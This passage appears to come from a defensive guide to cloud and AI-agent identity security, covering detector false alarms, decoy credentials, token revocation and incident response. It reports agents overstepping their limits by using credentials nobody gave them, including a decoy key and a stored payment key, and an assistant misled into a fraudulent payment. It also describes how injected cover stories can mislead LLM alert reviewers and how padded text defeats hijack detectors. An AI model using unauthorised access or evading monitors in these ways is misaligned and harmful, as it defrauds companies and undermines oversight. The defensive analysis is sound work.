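Published false-alarm rates can be far above 0.01%. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 6.7% for its detector. International travel caused about 38% of the false alarms, automated software releases 31%, and administrators working after hours 21%. The rate fell to 4.1% after the researchers let users register their trips, scored automated accounts separately and allowed for planned maintenance. With 50,000 uses a day, a 4.1% rate would mean about 2,050 false alerts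 a day.

### What published tests of detectors show

#### Cloud identities

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared detection methods in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day from 35 log sources. Its 26 types of attack included stolen sessions, insiders misusing privileges and services behaving in new ways. Canale measured how many attacks each method found before it produced more than ten false alarms a day:

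| Method | Attacks found at its usual settings | False alarms a day at those settings | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules adjusted to the company | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Adjusted rules and baselines, combined across linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The combined method gives each identity a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. A new signal of weight *w* changes the score to

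1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

If the payments agent appears at a new address, a signal with a weight of 0.5, its risk rises from 0 to 0.5. If it then gets a new credential, a signal with the same weight, its risk rises to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Frequent signals get less weight, and an identity's risk halves every six hours. Each signal also adds 40% of its weight to the risk of linked identities.

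Those links matter most for attacks that cross several systems. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the method found 81% of such attacks with the links and 62% without them. An up-to-date map of who can act as whom therefore helps with detection as well as audits.

These are best-case results because the simulation had complete logs. When Canale tried ten types of attack written after the rules had been adjusted, the combined method's detection rate was 30%, compared with 97% for the earlier types. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the testers' simulated attack within the limit only once.

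Canale also had language models review the alerts. They closed about 90% of the false ones, but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. An attacker could make this worse by writing a cover story into a field the models read, such as a note that the operations team had authorized a program for an urgent repair.

The better design sent the riskiest alerts directly to people and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. With Gemini 4, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three simulations, the model missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, but it missed four of 23 in three further simulations.

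Real company logs give a less complete answer. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, trained a model on about 57 days of AWS logs from each of five organizations and tested it on the next three. The model learned which accounts normally use which resources. A security expert then rated everything that the model or a simpler set of rules had flagged:

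| Result across the five organizations | Model | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped alerts | 1,066 | 3,358 |
| Alerts that the expert considered harmless | 942 (88%) | 3,282 (98%) |
| Alerts of medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |

The rules caught one medium-risk event that the model missed, in which a person deleted a storage folder by hand. The same account had already used that folder several times, so the model classified the deletion as normal activity. Nobody reviewed the events that neither method flagged, so the study can't show how many attacks both missed. Nandan and colleagues work for CrowdStrike, which sells security software, but they state this limitation plainly.

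#### Agent behaviour

Tests of detectors for hijacked agents often make attacks far too common. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then worked out how several detectors would do if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. These results use AgentDrift, a set of artificial records of agents' tool calls in email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks:

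| Detector | Hijacked sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of tools and simple behaviour | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Order of tool calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. It doesn't read tool outputs, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't influence it directly. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, the version using Claude caught 88.3% of hijacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of its flags would be correct.

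None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One had looked almost perfect on AgentDrift, but it had learned details of how the data was made. Its strongest sign of a harmless session was the number "2026". A company should therefore test a detector on its own agents before relying on it.

An attacker could exploit such clues. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the text containing each attack, the first detector in the table caught 3.3% of hijacks, down from 77.1%. They did not test whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

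Some detectors raise so many false alarms that they would be unusable even if attacks were common. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions one that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

#### Products with no published error rates

Buyers of many commercial products have to rely on the vendor's claims. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) notes that Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Azure Defender are closed systems, which makes their decisions hard to interpret. Brucato and Clark list Sysdig rules that apply to the eight-minute attack but don't report how often those rules flag harmless activity.

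Microsoft says its Defender products raised several alerts during Storm-2949's intrusion and helped analysts connect events on different systems. It doesn't say when the alerts were raised or give a false-alarm rate, and the group continued stealing stored data for several days. Buyers can ask a vendor for a trial on their own logs and count the false alarms.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary credential, is a fake or powerless key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Legitimate software has no reason to use one, so the false-alarm rate should be close to zero. The idea is older than AI agents. In 2018, Bourke and Grzelak's *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* described a system for deploying large numbers of decoy AWS credentials at the software company Atlassian.

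Dana's company could put decoys among the 12 real secrets in its store. If an intruder reads secrets in random order and is blocked immediately on reading a decoy, the company loses an average of 12/(*k* + 1) real secrets, where *k* is the number of decoys. The average loss would be six secrets with one decoy and three secrets with three decoys. The company's own programs would have to request secrets by name, because a program that loaded the whole store would read the decoys and trigger the block each time it started.

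Decoys need to be where an intruder will look. In Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, an AI agent ignored several decoys because it had already found a working key at a debugging address, which it used to export the protected records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model:

| Debugging address | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent |
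|---|---|---|
| Reveals a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The decoy added no measurable protection for the records, but it identified the attacker, which closing the address could not do. The experiments used one artificial target and models small enough to run locally, so stronger agents might behave differently.

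In another trial, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used a decoy it found instead, and the system blocked it. The alert was a false alarm in that there was no intruder, but the agent had still used a credential that nobody had given it, much like the assistant that took a payment key from the secret store. A company should investigate such an alert even if it finds no attacker.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds decoy tools to the agent's tool list, named for functions no legitimate task would need. It also plants fake credentials and checks values such as bank accounts against approved lists. The system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

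The approved lists raised far more alarms than the fake tools. The fake credentials raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that held them. Five attacks on Llama 3.3 got past the list of approved bank accounts because the model put spaces in the account numbers. A payment system should therefore standardize the format of account numbers before checking them.

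AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%. At that upper rate, a company running 5,000 agent tasks a day would still get about 40 false alarms daily.

### How quickly thieves try leaked keys

Decoys also let researchers measure how quickly attackers use stolen keys. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a five-day experiment with decoy AWS keys on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, someone used a key 30 to 105 seconds after collecting it. In a seventh, the delay was 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief's software processed keys in batches.

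Other experiments measured the time from publication, which includes the time thieves need to find the key. In nelson.cloud's *publishing fake aws api keys on my site*, the first alert came after about two minutes, and there were roughly ten alerts within about an hour. Entro posted working keys with limited permissions on sites such as GitHub and Reddit, and Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports an average time of 17 minutes and a minimum of nine. All three experiments are small, and Entro sells tools for protecting such keys.

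Owners are much slower to react. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys exposed on web pages. Such keys had stayed there for an average of 12 months.

A thief's first actions can also signal that a key is stolen. In one of CyberDesserts' cases, the thief checked the key's identity and then tried storage, email and notification services within about six minutes. CyberDesserts suggests an alarm when one key from one address uses at least three of these four services within ten minutes. A thief could evade this rule by changing address between requests, so it should count the services used by each key, regardless of address.

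The attackers in Entro's experiment skipped the identity check, so an alarm tied only to that check would have missed them. One looked up the account's spending, and another asked nine times which AI models were available.

### When blocking must be automatic

AWS takes about five minutes on average to deliver an audit record, and CyberDesserts gives a range of 5 to 15 minutes. Several attacks moved faster than a person relying on those records could:

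| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Thief tries a collected AWS key | 30 to 105 seconds |
| Storm-2949 reads dozens of secrets | 4 minutes |
| AWS delivers an audit record | About 5 minutes on average |
| Brucato and Clark's intruder gains administrator rights | 8 minutes |
| Investigators become confident about what happened | Hours or days, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* |

At JADEPUFFER's busiest pace, an intruder could read all 12 of the company's secrets before the first record arrived. To stop this, either the secret store must refuse the requests or a direct alert must trigger the block. Ghifiardi tested a direct alert on Google Cloud. After the attacker logged in to a decoy system, their valid token stopped working within 303 milliseconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

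A company also has to weigh the harm from wrongly blocking someone. Let *q* be the alert's precision, *L* the loss that would occur before a person could act, and *C* the cost of a wrong block. Automatic blocking pays on average when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

Suppose a false invoice would cost €2,000 and wrongly holding a payment costs €20 in staff time. With 1% precision, an automatic hold saves an average of €20 per alert and costs €19.80, a net gain of only €0.20. With 50% precision, it saves €1,000 and costs €10.

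For Dana's company, this suggests the following choices:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Request that breaks a fixed rule | Refuse it |
| Use of a decoy credential | Block that client for 15 minutes and alert a person |
| Many new reads from the secret store | Suspend the role's access to the store |
| New credential on a service account | Keep it inactive until the owner confirms it |
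| Unusual payment | Hold the payment |
| Other unusual behaviour with no second signal | Require a fresh login or send the alert to a person |

The 15-minute block in Ghifiardi's design limits the damage if a legitimate agent takes the bait, but someone has to follow up before the block ends. According to Mind's report on Truffle Security's study of leaked AWS keys, AWS had placed 929 active users under a policy that limits what a compromised key can do. Their keys still worked because nobody had replaced or disabled them.

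An attacker may also try to trigger a block, for example to stop the payments agent on the day salaries are due. Ghifiardi's system therefore accepted alerts only from a verified sensor and rejected forged, repeated or outdated ones. In the cloud test, it identified clients by their network address, so a block could also shut out innocent programs that share the address. Blocking a particular credential or running copy of an agent is safer.

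### When a misled agent looks normal

None of the token or impersonation signals would detect the fraudulent €1,900 payment that the assistant made when Dana asked only for a summary. Storm-2949 hid in a similar way by using ordinary management functions, but it still had to take over accounts and register its own device, which a supplier who misleads the assistant doesn't need to do.

A monitor such as AlignmentCheck might detect that the payment didn't fit Dana's request, but limiting the assistant's permissions to those required for the task would block the payment more reliably.

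If Dana had asked the assistant to pay all overdue North invoices, the same payment would have matched her request. The supplier, amount and timing could all look normal, and a stricter baseline would mostly flag legitimate payments. The evidence of fraud would be outside the identity chain, perhaps in a warehouse record showing that the goods never arrived.

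## Cutting off access and recovering after misuse

Suppose an alert shows that an intruder is using the credential for the assistant's cloud role. Blocking that credential won't end the intrusion if the intruder also has a refresh token, copies of some of the 12 secrets or a new key of their own. Dana's company has to close all these routes, in an order that keeps the intruder from using one to reopen another.

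### The order of action

1. Preserve the records. Stop any automatic deletion of logs, and save the agent's current task, its working memory and the list of its tokens.
2. Stop the agent's running tasks, including scheduled work and anything it has handed to other agents.
3. Disable the principal at the identity provider so that it can't get new tokens.
4. Revoke its refresh tokens and any access that other services have granted it.
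5. Rotate (replace) every secret that the principal could read.
6. Remove the credentials, roles and trusted identity providers that the intruder added.
7. Restore access in stages.

Stopping the agent before saving its memory may destroy the text that misled it. If the logs already go to a separate account, saving the memory first should take only moments. When money is leaving the company, one person can save the records while another stops the agent.

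Disabling the principal while its tasks are still running can make matters worse, because the agent's calls start to fail and it may look for another credential, such as a stored payment key, to finish its work. Zhou and Zhang's survey also warns that a delegated agent can continue after the delegating agent has changed its plan. The order to stop therefore has to reach the payments agent as well as the orchestrator.

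Revoking tokens before disabling the principal achieves little, because software with a workload identity can simply request new ones.

Rotating secrets while an intruder still has access can expose the new ones. This may have happened to Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February. The team rotated its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to code that stole credentials. The team contained the attack in about three hours, but three days later the attackers returned, published more malicious versions and made internal repositories public.

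Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the team rotated the credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once. During that time, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the replacements. Mondoo describes this as a possibility, so it is unclear whether the missed credentials or the slow rotation did more harm.

Steps 5 and 6 partly overlap. In the ConnectWise attack, agents added new credentials to applications in some customers' tenants, and such a credential might be able to read a secret store. The company has to remove anything the attackers added that can access the store before putting new secrets there. It can keep searching for other additions afterwards.

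The company could restore the assistant's access in stages, because restoring everything at once would let an intruder who still had access use the whole system again. The assistant could first read North invoices, then those from the other regions, and make payments only after a day in which nobody has tried an old credential. An attempt to use one would show that someone still has a copy.

Staff should also expect a delay when restoring access. Microsoft warns that when an administrator disables a user and immediately re-enables the account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Someone who mistook this delay for a fault might loosen other settings to get the account working.

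### The 73 Microsoft repositories

The evidence of incomplete rotation is weaker in a 2026 Microsoft case than in the Trivy case, although the Microsoft case is often cited as an example. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes two attacks. On 19 May, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft software package, within 35 minutes. On 5 June, someone added malicious files to the project's source code on GitHub, apparently through the same contributor's account. When a developer opened the project in a tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, the files ran a program that stole credentials.

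Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. One held a tool that customers' build pipelines load whenever they deploy certain applications, so those pipelines stopped working. A fast block can cause an outage for people who had no part in the incident, so a company should know in advance who depends on anything it may have to disable.

TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reported that Microsoft had apparently never rotated the secrets stolen in May. OpenSourceMalware, whose researchers proposed this theory, was more cautious, writing in *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them". The software company Cloudsmith thought incomplete rotation was likely, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*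 (2026).

Kurmi gives two other possible explanations. The attackers may have stolen fresh credentials from the contributor, who could have opened an infected project, or they may have used another person's token and faked the author's name.

Microsoft has confirmed much less. It told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while investigating "potential malicious content", restored some of them, and notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded material. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* says that Microsoft later restored all of them and described them as safe. Microsoft had not confirmed the theory of an incomplete cleanup, and Techzine notes that it had not confirmed any link between the two incidents either. It is also unclear how many of the 73 repositories contained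 malicious code, since Kurmi documents the planted files in only one.

If the contributor's computer was still infected, new credentials would not have helped, because the malicious program could have stolen those too. Responders should clean or replace an infected machine before installing new credentials on it.

### Which of the 12 secrets to change first

The intruder could read all 12 secrets, so the company has to change all 12. If the store's log shows that the intruder read only three, the company can change those three first. It still has to change the other nine unless it is certain that the log is complete.

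Suppose the store holds the secrets below. The top group comes first because an intruder could use those secrets to obtain the replacements for the others.

| Order | Secrets | What a thief could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Identity provider administration key, cloud deployment key, code repository token, shared mailbox password | Create credentials, change the software or reset other passwords |
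| 5–6 | Payment system key, bank connection key | Move money |
| 7–9 | Supplier database password, invoice database password, backup storage key | Copy or alter records |
| 10–12 | Exchange-rate service key, chat notification key, test system password | Cause limited harm |

This order applies to creating the replacement keys. The company should disable the old payment and bank keys immediately, even if the new ones aren't ready, because a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one.

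Some of these secrets give access to systems that contain more secrets. Code repositories and mailboxes often contain secrets, so the company has to search them and add any it finds to the list.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

A service that checks self-contained tokens without asking the identity provider accepts a revoked one until it expires.

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, reports that an access token issued by Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, may keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens. OAuth has a standard request for revoking a token, but Entra ID doesn't support it, and the request would notify only the identity provider, not the services that accept the token.

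Suppose a company detects the theft of a one-hour token ten minutes after the identity provider issued it. Even if the company revokes the token immediately, the intruder can keep using it for 50 minutes at any service that doesn't check for revocation. At JADEPUFFER's busiest pace, that is enough time for 214 operations.

Sub-agents can extend an intruder's access by exchanging tokens. If an agent exchanged the stolen token just before it expired and received a new one-hour token, the intruder would keep access for almost 110 minutes after detection. Checking for revocation at every exchange prevents this.

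### Short lifetimes, online checks and shared signals

A company can reduce the delay between revoking access and services rejecting the token in three ways. It can make tokens expire sooner, have each service check with the identity provider that a token is still valid, or have the identity provider notify services when something changes.

The last method has a standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) announced the final version in September 2025. CAEP defines the messages, and the related Shared Signals Framework defines how to deliver them. For example, when an administrator ends a session, the identity provider sends a signed "session revoked" message to each participating service, which can then reject tokens it would otherwise accept.

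*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) also defines messages for reporting changes to credentials, token claims and risk levels. The standard covers "robotic users" as well as people. Its list of credential types doesn't include API keys, but a sender and receiver can agree to add other types.

The methods compare as follows for the stolen one-hour token. The load for online checks is calculated from the earlier figure of 50,000 token uses a day.

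| Method | Access left after revocation | Load | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | 50 minutes | 24 renewals a day for each program that runs constantly | Programs stop within an hour if the identity provider goes down |
| Five-minute token, checked locally | Up to 5 minutes | 288 renewals a day for each such program | Programs stop within 5 minutes |
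| Online check for every request | Almost none | 50,000 checks a day | The service must refuse everyone or risk accepting revoked tokens |
| Shared signals | Usually seconds to minutes | One message per event to each service | A lost message leaves the token working until it expires |

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and called them a "blunt object" that harmed reliability and users' experience without eliminating the risk. ERNW reports that Microsoft also rejected online checks as too resource-intensive to run on every request. Microsoft chose shared signals for Entra ID, in a system called Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE).

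ERNW tested how quickly four Microsoft services reacted to events such as a password reset or a disabled account. It sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused the token, and repeated each test three times. SharePoint and Teams usually reacted within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. All four enforced restrictions on network location immediately. Three runs per test are too few for precise averages, but they show that even an ordinary revocation can take minutes. Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

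The limited coverage of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is a larger problem than its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources that ERNW could check, only 33 supported CAE, and Azure's secret store and file storage showed no sign of supporting it. A program must also request a token that CAE can revoke, so a thief with a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can avoid CAE by requesting an ordinary access token.

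CAE can also make a missed event more harmful, because Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. If the stolen token had that lifetime and no revocation message arrived, the intruder could keep using it for another 27 hours and 50 minutes. Only seven of the 33 resources issued tokens that long in ERNW's tests. Administrators can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

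A company that buys products that support CAEP should check which events they handle. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, but a product doesn't have to support all three. Some changes may also take longer than others to reach services. Microsoft says a change to a user's groups can take up to a day, so removing Dana from a group is a poor emergency measure unless an administrator also revokes her sessions.

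For Dana's company, online checks make sense at the payment system and the secret store because these receive relatively few requests and misuse there could do the most harm. If a check fails, both should refuse the request. Shared signals or short lifetimes are enough for reading invoices.

### Revoking one link in a delegation graph

After an incident, a company may want to end one agent's right to use another without stopping everything else that depends on it. Suppose an invoice orchestrator and a payroll orchestrator both use a payments agent, which in turn uses a currency agent at an outside bank. The payroll orchestrator has its own authorization from the finance department. If the company withdraws the invoice orchestrator's right to use the payments agent, should the payments agent stop?

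Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as one independent, valid path still connects it to a trusted starting point. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *R* is the set of withdrawn links, the agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*),

where reach means all the agents that a trusted starting point can reach, and the backslash means "without". The rule compares who had authority before the change with who has it afterwards. The payments agent keeps its authority because the payroll path remains, and so does the bank's agent.

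Simpler rules revoke either too much or too little. A rule that revokes everything downstream would stop the payments agent and delay salaries. A rule that works only inside the company could miss the bank's agent when there is no payroll path and both agents should stop.

When a company withdraws several links at once, the program also has to calculate their effects together. If the company withdraws both the invoice link and the payroll link, a program that considers each separately will conclude both times that another path remains, and revoke nothing. In tests on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

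In the main evaluation, the researchers ran 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input 20 times each, then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. In 320 of these, a shared agent still had another valid path.

| Rule | Withdrawals with the correct result | Shared agents that kept their access |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Revoke everything downstream | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
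| Revoke downstream agents in one organization only | 49.0% | Not reported |

VERA's perfect score partly reflects the test's design, which used VERA's own rule to define the correct result. The other rules' failures are more informative, but the researchers chose the workflows, so the percentages may differ in real companies. Shared agents seem to be common. Of 47 workflow graphs from open-source LangGraph applications, 31 had an agent or step with more than one parent.

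VERA also uses signed records so that a service can check the result without asking a central authority. In the LangGraph tests, it rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorized signature or hide a link. Checking the signed evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took less than half a second.

The design doesn't deliver revocations to the services, so the delays described above still apply. Its rule also suits only agents that need just one authorization. If a payment needs approval from two departments, losing either approval should end the agent's authority to make it.

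The rule is also wrong for an agent that an intruder may control. In the intrusion at Dana's company, the payments agent runs under the stolen cloud role, so the company should stop it completely, even though payroll still has a valid right to use it. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent is appropriate after a key theft. VERA is useful once the company knows which agents are safe and wants to withdraw only particular links.

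### Rehearsing the response

A drill can show whether all this works before a real incident. It's best to use a test copy of the system with imitation payments:

1. A tester receives copies of an access token, a refresh token and one of the secrets, and adds a new credential to the service account.
2. The tester starts a long task that the orchestrator passes to the payments agent.
3. The responders receive only the alert and carry out the seven steps.
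4. The tester tries every credential at every service every ten seconds, and also tries to renew and exchange the tokens.
5. The tester compares the responders' list of credentials with the full list.

Reasonable pass marks for Dana's company would be:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop an agent | From the alert to the last action by the agent or any agent working for it | 1 minute for an automatic stop, 15 minutes if a person has to act |
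| Share of credentials found | Credentials that the responders disabled or replaced, divided by all those the intruder could use | 100% |
| Access remaining after revocation | From the revocation to the last request that a service accepts | None at the payment system or secret store, 5 minutes elsewhere |

Agents that can read secrets or make payments need the automatic stop, because 15 minutes is long enough for a fast intruder to steal everything in the secret store.

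Responders have to find every credential because a single missed one can let the intruder return. The assistant has 18 credentials, counting the 12 secrets and the six in its identity chain. If responders had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would find all 18 only about 40% of the time. An up-to-date inventory will improve those odds more than a faster search.

The company should repeat the test for remaining access several times and judge by the longest delay, since ERNW found that the delay for the same service could be seconds in one run and minutes in the next. If the payment system still accepts a revoked token, the company should add an online check there and run the drill again.
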